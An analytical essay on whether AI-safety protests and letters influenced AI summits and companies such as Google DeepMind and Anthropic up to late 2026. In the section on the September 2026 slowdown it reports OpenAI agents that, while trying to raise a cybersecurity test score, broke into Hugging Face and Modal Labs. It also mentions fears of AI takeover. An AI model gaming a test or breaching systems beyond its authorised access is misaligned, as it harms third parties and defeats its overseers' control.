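The commitments may matter more because governments have done little to enforce voluntary pledges. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the government test their models before release, but three had still not done so by late April 2024. People outside government therefore have to check the pledges and complain, which volunteers can do. But volunteers can only embarrass a company, because the commitments contain no penalty and a company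 can rewrite its own framework if it gives its reasons.

### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, leaving out the word "safety", which Britain had used in the title of the first summit. PauseAI organised protests in several countries around the time of the meeting, demanding a treaty to pause AI. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Organisers moved the international scientific report on AI safety to a side event and featured company executives most prominently.

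A draft of the summit statement leaked the week before and contained very little on safety, Westminster Extra reported. The final version ran to 799 words and concentrated on economic opportunity, according to the Deccan Herald opinion article *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. There is no sign that safety became more prominent between the draft and the final version, as it should have if the protests had influenced the text. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK had wanted Britain to lead on safety, but Prime Minister Keir Starmer didn't attend.

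People with more power than the protesters wanted a different kind of summit. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* describes how President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to raise money and to present France as an alternative to American and Chinese leadership in AI. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The blogger thezvi says in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the American delegation insisted on weakening the summit's statement and then refused to sign it.

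The change didn't satisfy Bletchley's critics either. They had objected to its focus on future risks and to Big Tech's leading role. Later hosts moved away from future risks but gave companies at least as much prominence.

Before India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* warned that safety might disappear from the agenda entirely. Twelve of PauseAI's national groups took part in a joint email campaign. PauseAI's petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, had 3,889 signatures at one count, a small number for an international campaign. PauseAI later judged the campaign a successful test of its infrastructure, which it may have been, but the summit did not produce the treaty PauseAI wanted.

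Activists opposed the summits' shift towards investment and adoption but failed to prevent it. They may have slowed it, although the next host gave safety less attention even after protests had spread from six countries before Bletchley to thirteen before Seoul. The hosts' interests explain the agendas much better than the number of protests does.

### What could still reveal an influence

The best evidence would be successive drafts of the declarations. If British officials added the warning about catastrophic harm after meeting campaigners, or copied their wording, the activists could credibly claim influence. Notes from Teo's roundtable could show who suggested a pause and whether they mentioned the protests. For Seoul, the most useful documents would be the first draft of the companies' commitments and any emails about what prompted it.

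Testimony from summit organisers would help too. Clifford led the negotiations at Bletchley, according to TIME, so he should know whether protesters came up in them. He had publicly rejected a pause beforehand, so an admission from him that protesters had affected the text would be strong evidence. Researchers could also request the British records, although officials can withhold papers if releasing them might damage relations with other countries.

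Campaigners' influence would be easier to test if they published their preferred wording before a host circulated its first draft. Their next opportunity may be outside the AI summits, at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. ControlAI's parliamentary supporters have asked Britain to seek an agreement on superintelligence there, and anyone can then compare that request with the agenda Britain chooses.

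## Have protests changed what AI companies do?

Activists got Google DeepMind to disclose information it had declined to give journalists, and they may have helped improve how the company reports its safety tests. There is no public evidence that a protest has delayed or stopped any AI model. Several other claims are harder to judge. In this section, an effect is "shown" if a company acted in direct response to activists, "plausible" if activism is one of several possible causes, and "unsupported" if the evidence is little more than timing.

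### What the labs said in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't commit to it. When podcast interviewers asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers, Pichai replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on, and that a pause couldn't work without governments. OpenAI had written a month before the letter that the most advanced developers might "at some point" have to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. It didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

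Pichai mainly objected to stopping alone. A conditional pause would meet that objection, so a lab leader who accepts one now has changed his position less since 2023 than it appears.

### Google's missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety testing. At the Seoul summit the year before, Google had promised to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing its models. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the release was experimental and a report would come with the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already given the model to all its free users.

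Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the gap on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google would not tell them whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. A week later it published a short model card, the document in which it usually describes safety tests. On 28 April it added 17 pages of detail, which mentioned external testers without naming them.

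PauseAI's own dated account, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, shows that all this happened before the group protested. If outside pressure produced the April documents, it came from journalists and AI governance experts.

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It had told the local paper to expect more than 100 people and afterwards called the protest its biggest yet, but Transformer put the crowd at a few dozen. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI demands that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and say which agencies and outside groups test each model and when.

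These requests were much smaller than a pause, which PauseAI described on the same page as its ultimate goal. Google DeepMind told Foot that it would "continue to evolve" its testing and reporting (*Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*), a statement that didn't commit it to any specific change. A longer technical report appeared in late June, but Google had promised one in May, so the protest probably didn't cause it.

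### The letter and Google's reply

On 29 August PauseAI UK made the same three demands in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. The *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) has 63 parliamentary signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Only 14 were MPs, and the others were peers, including two bishops, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, so the letter was closer to ordinary grassroots pressure than most of ControlAI's work in Westminster.

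Google DeepMind accepted none of the criticism, saying that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But it also told TIME, which had the letter before publication, that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AI Security Institute only after releasing it. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among its other testers.

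This disclosure is the best-supported effect of any protest on an AI company, and it counts as shown. Journalists had asked about the institute in April and got no answer. In August a journalist asked about a letter from 63 politicians, and Google answered, even though the answer was embarrassing. TIME deserves part of the credit, since the letter might have achieved nothing without a reporter following up. By August, Google might also have told anyone who asked, even without the letter.

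Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025), said that the company had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" (the AI Security Institute). It named the same three testing companies and referred readers to a model card.

| What the activists had asked for | What Google did when it launched Gemini 3 Pro |
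|---|---|
| Count a model as deployed once the public can use it | Called the release a preview, but had a model card ready |
| Publish a timetable for future safety reports | Announced no timetable |
| Name the testers of each model and say when they tested it | Named the institute and three companies, but gave no testing dates |

Google had therefore partly met the third demand and, in practice, some of the first. The letter plausibly contributed to this. Once the company had given TIME the names, it had nothing to lose by repeating them in November, and it had good reason to avoid another story about a missing report. The change was limited, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outsiders tested an earlier, similar version of the model for its potential to help people make chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't name them, calling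 them only "third party evaluator(s)".

### Why did the British institute get Gemini 3 early?

The claim about early access is more important, because a government can do more with a model before its release than after. PauseAI UK told potential donors that the access came "a couple of months" after the letter. The gap was 81 days, so that is accurate, if slightly generous. The group didn't say outright that the letter was the reason for the access, and at least four other explanations would fit.

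| Explanation | Evidence for it | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Google went back to its usual practice | The institute had an earlier Gemini model before its release | The dates on which the institute received each Gemini model |
| Press criticism | Reporters had been asking about the institute since April | Google emails from the spring about testing the next model |
| European rules | The EU's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators | Compliance plans that give the code as the reason |
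| A closer partnership with the British government | Google and the institute announced one on 11 December | Records showing that they had agreed on early access before 29 August |
| PauseAI UK's letter | Google did what the signatories wanted within three months | A Google message citing the letter, or a change of plan just after it |

The first explanation looks strongest. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Google DeepMind was among the companies that agreed at Bletchley to government testing. By early 2024 the institute had access to the unreleased Gemini Ultra, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which cited the Financial Times. The handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore looks like a lapse by a company that usually cooperated, and such companies often return to their normal practice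 whether or not anyone complains.

Suppose there was an 80% chance that Google would have given early access without the letter. Someone who initially thought it 20% likely that the letter influenced Google should then raise that estimate to at most 24% after learning that Google gave access. The letter would matter more if Gemini 2.5 Pro was the start of a new practice, in which Google responded to growing competition by releasing models faster and giving government testers access later. The dates when the institute received the models between Gemini Ultra and Gemini 3 would help show whether Google's practice had changed.

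The European rules are a weaker alternative explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires companies that sign it to have qualified outsiders assess their models, unless a model has already been proven comparably safe or the company can't find an evaluator. This requirement could explain why Google wanted outside testers, but not why it chose a British government body.

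The December partnership is harder to dismiss. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, describe an agreement to share models, data and ideas, and say that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023. The two sides had probably been negotiating for some time, which would have given the company an obvious reason to hand over its new model early. It would also have given the company a reason to settle a public row about the last model, so the letter could have had an effect because of the negotiations.

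Comparing Google with labs that received no such letter would help a lot. In January 2026 an MP asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Anthropic later let the institute assess Claude Mythos, a model the company considered too dangerous to release. PauseAI UK had addressed its letter only to Google, so labs evidently give this kind of access for other reasons too.

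On this evidence, the letter plausibly influenced the access but probably wasn't decisive. Early access did not give the institute a veto over releases. The Verge noted in 2024 that no policy stopped a company from releasing a model that the testers had found risky.

Google's response is also weak evidence of how other companies would react. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had picked Google because it was nearby, and that other companies' apparent violations worried it too. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool 22 days before publishing a safety report, the same delay as Google's first model card. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so British politicians' opinions matter to it. A company without that connection could more easily ignore them.

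### What the hunger strikers asked for

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global AI race. He also wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to put other people at risk. Reichstadter told Futurism that his goal was "to either stop work, or receive an explanation". He handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later the company had not publicly responded, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025).

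Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet soon began their own fast outside Google DeepMind. *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* records that Trazzi began by calling on the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race. His specific request, that Hassabis publicly commit DeepMind to a conditional pause, was more modest. Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat.

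Mikhail Samin, who criticised the strikes while they were under way, thought the other labs would almost certainly never agree unless the American government made them, so the promise would not constrain anyone. He suggested asking DeepMind to call on governments to stop everyone instead. Another commenter thought this was the plan's strength, because DeepMind could accept while giving up almost nothing and the campaign would get a publicity victory. Both points seem right. The demand was easy to grant because it required so little, which also means that a company's agreement would be only weak evidence that it was ready to stop.

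The strikes drew press coverage and inspired further protest. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which introduced a documentary about the London protest, Trazzi mentioned coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. He said he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and he went on to start Stop the AI Race, which took up the same demand. These effects on the press and the movement are well supported, but Anthropic gave Reichstadter no public answer in the first two weeks of his strike, and Google DeepMind made no promise while Trazzi was fasting.

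### What Hassabis said at Davos

In January 2026 Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause too.

"I think so," Hassabis replied. "I've been on record saying what I'd like to see happen." He said he had always dreamed that, as human-level AI approached, the best researchers would complete the final steps together in an international body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

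Activists soon cited the exchange. At the London march in February, PauseAI told reporters that Hassabis had said he would support a pause in principle, and urged other chief executives to do the same. Before its San Francisco march in March, Stop The AI Race (2026) told supporters that Hassabis had said he was open to a conditional pause, which it called "the main ask" of the protest outside DeepMind.

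These are fair descriptions of what he said, but he gave less than Trazzi had asked for. Trazzi wanted a statement that DeepMind would halt if the other major labs did. Hassabis said only that he thought he would advocate for a pause in that situation, and explained why agreement among companies wouldn't be enough. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who wrote in his newsletter that this was "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon.

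There is also little reason to think the hunger strike changed Hassabis's mind. Although the demand came before his answer, he presented that answer as a view he had long held, and Pichai had said in 2023 that a pause needed other companies and governments. Hassabis also gave his answer at Davos, in a week when several lab leaders said everyone would probably be better off if they slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Amodei, speaking alongside Hassabis, warned about companies racing so fast that "there's no guardrails", according to the World Economic Forum.

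The campaign may have influenced Chang's question more than the answer she received. Her hypothetical was very close to what Trazzi had demanded four months earlier, and journalists had covered the strike. She or a producer could plausibly have come across the idea in that coverage, though anyone who remembered the 2023 open letter could also have thought of it. Chang could settle this by saying where the question came from.

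Whatever prompted it, the answer helped campaigners. On 21 March Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to commit to a conditional pause. The organisers could now say that the head of a rival lab had more or less accepted their demand. They also quoted Amodei's remark at Davos that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race, and a clause in OpenAI's charter about no longer competing with a lab that was closer to human-level AI. The event page lists 189 attendees, close to the usual estimate of about 200.

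By July 2026 Trazzi believed that chief executives were listening. He may have been right, but an organiser's impression is poor evidence of influence, and chief executives can listen to protesters without changing their plans.

Then, on 5 August, Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, leaving Koray Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). The campaign's best quotation now came from someone who no longer ran the lab. A written company policy would have stayed in force after his move, but Kavukcuoglu can reasonably say he never made the remark.

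### What the companies did in the meantime

AI development continued despite the protests. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about two months after the fast outside its offices, and in the same announcement Pichai, its chief executive, said the company was getting advanced capabilities to the world "faster than ever". This suggests that protests hadn't slowed Google, though Pichai might not have told investors if they had. Anthropic held back Mythos from general release in 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, and nothing suggests that protesters affected the decision.

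Anthropic also moved away from what the activists wanted. In February 2026, according to Stop the AI Race, it "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. This was less than six months after Reichstadter's strike began outside its office, and a month before the march there. The organisers also accused OpenAI of weakening its safety commitments as it restructured into a for-profit company.

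Like the companies' promise at Seoul, the commitment that Anthropic reportedly dropped was to stop even if competitors continued. A company unwilling to stop alone might still agree to stop together with everyone else, so the change doesn't prove that Anthropic would reject the campaign's demand. But a promise to stop alone is worth more, because a company can keep it without waiting for others. Protest didn't preserve that commitment. Activists could argue that Anthropic would have weakened its commitments further without them, but there is no evidence for that.

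### Effects on employees and costs

Protesters outside an office reach the employees as well as the chief executive. Reichstadter said he was looking for ten people of integrity at Anthropic. Trazzi reported encouragement from employees of Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Sony who passed him in the street, and later said that DeepMind staff had supported the strike internally. These reports are believable because many lab employees worry about the same risks, but it isn't clear how many employees were supportive or whether any of them acted differently as a result. There is no evidence so far that these employees influenced company decisions. Such an effect would become plausible if some of them said that meeting the strikers had led them to raise the issue with managers or to leave.

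The clearest collective action by employees before the autumn was a letter in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several competing labs called on Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to "pace" AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than anyone could understand or control. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, called the agreement striking because relations between the companies were so bitter.

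The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point, so they stopped short of the protesters' main demand. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to make a slowdown possible later, which partly resembles the conditional pause. They also had reasons for concern apart from the protests. Fortune's report came eight days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, and people inside the labs can see the technology improving for themselves. Protest may have made it easier for the signatories to speak publicly, but showing that would require their testimony.

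StopAI's blockades have presumably also made OpenAI spend money on guards and lawyers and taken up managers' time, but this is unlikely to affect how fast a company of that size develops AI. Court cases could matter more if they forced executives to testify, because activists could then learn what the company knew about the risks and how it had discussed the protests.

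## What made AI company leaders call for a slowdown in September 2026?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. Within nine hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. The four leaders endorsed much less than a pause. The main causes were probably AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face hack that July. Employees' warnings probably affected the timing. Activists may have helped indirectly, but there is no public evidence that they changed any leader's mind.

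### From the hack to the essay

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, in an incident the company disclosed on 21 July, were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. They also broke into Modal Labs. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

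A week later, lab employees published their letter to Washington, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argued that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. The letter's website lists 1,171 signatories, while other counts go as high as 1,300. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its next model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, Axios reported. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone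 to slow the AI race* (2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Jan Leike's similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the difference to Coxon's colleagues agreeing with him in public. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our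 lives* (2026).

Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, at 10 a.m. Eastern time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz counted this as agreement among the four biggest labs, which was a little generous in Google DeepMind's case because Hassabis no longer ran the lab. Musk's agreement was less of a change than it seemed, since he had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

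### The reasons Amodei gave

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face hack. He thought a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one behind the hack, could have done catastrophic damage, and that in 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

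The change was real. In an earlier essay Amodei had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

Protest was not one of his two reasons. He linked to the 2023 open letter and said a pause had made little sense at the time. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so studying them during a pause would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

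His account of his motives is useful but not conclusive, because executives have reasons to play down outside pressure. Each explanation therefore needs support from other evidence.

### The hack and faster progress

If the hack caused the shift, leaders should have changed their position after 21 July, as Altman did. By 29 July he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, and he later told a podcast that society might need time to adapt to the new capabilities. He had also paused training, which required him to give up more than a statement would have.

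The hack can't explain how Anthropic's shift began, because the shift began almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. At the same time, it said that its model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.

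Faster progress fits this timing better. If it was the cause, the people most worried should have been those who could see unreleased models, and their main worry should have been AI research automating itself, which was the subject of the employees' letter. Evidence of faster progress kept growing up to the week of the essay. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", and two days later that an unreleased model had solved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

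Not all leaders who saw the same events reached the same conclusion. In August Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. The hack and the acceleration seem to have prompted calls for a slowdown from leaders who already took loss of control seriously.

### Warnings from employees

Coxon's resignation could have prompted Amodei's essay, given the timing. Amodei linked to Pachocki's post of 6 September, so he must have finished writing that week, though he may have started much earlier. Berkowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. The day after publishing it, Amodei reportedly told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

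The resignation is more likely to have affected when Amodei published his plan than what he proposed. The plan included giving outsiders permanent access to Anthropic's offices and systems, which the company is unlikely to have worked out in four days. Drafts from before 8 September would show whether the proposals predated the resignation. Coxon also can't have caused Anthropic's call in June or Amodei's signature in July.

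The influence of the employees' letter is easier to see. Amodei described the goal of his plan as "pacing the frontier" and linked the phrase to the letter's website. But the pressure didn't come only from employees, since Amodei had signed the letter himself and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The letter may have mattered most because it showed each company that its rivals' senior staff were worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing.

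### Congress and commercial motives

Some signs suggest that AI companies may have proposed mild rules to head off harsher legislation. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and dozens of members of Congress were demanding action. On the day of the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law requiring tests of frontier models, with power to block unsafe ones. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published its own case for mandatory national safety requirements days earlier.

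But the threat from Washington wasn't immediate. Solender reported on 11 September that the House would sit for only four more days before the election and that its Republican leaders seemed to feel no urgency. The Trump administration was hostile to slowing down, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Companies might still have been preparing for a Democratic Congress in 2027, which would explain their interest in federal rules but not why Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause.

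Critics suspected commercial motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture (rules that protect established companies from competitors) or an "election-season psyop".

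Altman said in an interview released on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That would be an odd choice if the companies wanted to impress investors before selling shares to the public. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

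Alexander makes a good case that the fear is sincere. But leaders had held that fear for years, so it can't by itself explain why they acted in September, and sincere people can still prefer a slowdown that suits their company. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk also had a financial tie, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. Commercial interests therefore probably influenced the form of the proposals more than the decision to make them.

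### Did activists play a part?

If protests had directly moved these leaders, we might expect a leader or colleague to mention them, or a company to adopt the protesters' language. So far there is only weak evidence of this kind, and the leaders spoke of "pacing" rather than pausing. All four leaders' companies had drawn protests since September 2025, but activists chose them because they were the leading labs, which were also likely to see recursive self-improvement first.

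The history also gives little reason to credit the activists, who had been demanding a pause since 2023 without getting a response like this one. Their protests had grown by the summer of 2026, but the technology had changed far more. Axios described lab founders and chief scientists as taking up a campaign that once belonged to AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. That suggests these groups supported a slowdown before the founders did, but it doesn't show that they persuaded them.

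Activists more plausibly influenced the leaders through employees. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google who signed the July letter, said that many prominent AI leaders, including Hassabis, had publicly supported the ability to slow down. She may have been thinking of his answer at Davos. If so, the hunger strike could have prompted the interviewer's question, Hassabis's answer could have made it safer for employees to sign, and Amodei could then have built on their letter. None of these links is certain, and Chan's comment begins with how quickly the technology was advancing.

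Activists could also have influenced the executives through politicians. Sen. Bernie Sanders urged AI chief executives in August to support a pause in development, and activists may have influenced him. But he was one senator in the minority, and the executives rejected the pause he wanted.

There is no sign that protesters influenced Coxon. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left because of the pressure to race and because models were becoming harder to monitor. He also pointed to the recent hacking incidents. He gave up equity that would have vested two months later, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

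The leaders would probably have made much the same statements if nobody had ever protested outside their offices. The activists probably contributed by keeping the idea of a coordinated slowdown under discussion during the years when the labs had little interest in it, though researchers and professional advocates were doing that too. For example, twelve days before the hack became public, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report recommending that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown".

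### The charge of coordination

Wang alleges in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, that effective altruists coordinated the push for a slowdown. The employees' letter is central to that allegation. The letter's organisers acknowledged help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, and Wang points to the jobs and donations of Guidelight's leaders. Page Hedley had been active in effective altruism since 2015 and had worked for Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Steven Adler had donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

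Like the funding links behind the federal bills, these don't show that anyone deceived the signatories or directed the leaders. Emails planning the letter before the hack, or payments for recruiting signatories, would be much better evidence. Wang's account also fits poorly with the order of events, because Anthropic had called for a way to pause in June. And if OpenAI helped write the letter, it was coordinating with the nonprofits rather than being their victim.

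Encode, which grew out of student volunteering, is the letter's closest link to grassroots activism, but "organisational support" could mean anything from running a website to drafting the text. The signatories had their own reasons to worry, so many might well have signed a similar letter without the nonprofits.

Others made a similar charge against Coxon. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, says Coxon had a fellowship at a London "college of political technology" in 2021 and a scholarship from an effective altruist funder in 2022, though Goertzel concedes the exact sum is "online gossip". Coxon had also clearly arranged some publicity, because the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post. This suggests that he was worried about AI before he joined the labs and wanted people to hear him, but it doesn't make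 Hubinger's agreement any less genuine.

Guidelight and Encode do not seem to have replied publicly. However, Johnston (2026) answered similar accusations in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, a month before Wang's article. He collected more than 10,000 posts and found that attacks on AI safety advocates jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation, many of them from accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House. Johnston founded the Midas Project, so he is not a neutral observer. He also selected accounts that were already promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from industry. He accepts that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI too. Neither he nor Wang has evidence of why Amodei wrote his essay.

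### What the leaders endorsed

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The others mostly endorsed the general direction. The table compares his plan with what the activist groups had been asking for.

| What activists wanted | What Amodei proposed |
|---|---|
| A halt to training more capable systems (PauseAI) | Slower improvement, while training continues |
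| A promise to stop if every other major lab does (Stop the AI Race) | Shared limits on the rate of progress, with government support |
| Independent auditors to monitor a pause (PauseAI UK) | Outside evaluators with employee-like access, to check safety practices and report incidents |
| A treaty giving an international agency control over more powerful systems (PauseAI) | A range of possible agreements, from banning AI for biological weapons to a "speed limit" on self-improving AI |
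| A ban on superintelligence (ControlAI) | No ban |

The evaluators are the nearest match. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could be very important, because nobody can enforce a slowdown without knowing what companies are training. But under Amodei's plan, they would check companies that were still building more powerful AI. Even Coxon went further than Amodei, suggesting that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

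Coordinating also carries a legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need more than the statements of 12 September, because publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is not by itself an agreement to restrict competition. The suit could still make executives reluctant to promise a conditional pause, which depends on competitors acting together. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

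### What the companies did next

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In September he had discussed such a limit as one of the harder things for rival countries to agree on, so proposing it for domestic law brought him somewhat closer to the activists. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, but he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

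OpenAI's record is mixed. It delayed work on Astra before any law required it to, but released the model about a month later. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, even as its leaders called for more oversight. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month as Altman's endorsement, OpenAI said it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company can pursue that goal and still support pacing only if it is willing to miss the date.

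AI companies kept producing new models. Anthropic released two on 9 November, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model OpenAI released in September.

On 20 November the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would have grown by about half between Amodei's first essay and METR's report. This is far from a pause, but the trend mostly reflects models from before September, so it is a poor test of whether the leaders kept their word. Companies also take months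 to train and test a model, so any slowdown that began that autumn might not be visible until well into 2027.

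## Has activism shifted public opinion or what politicians can say?

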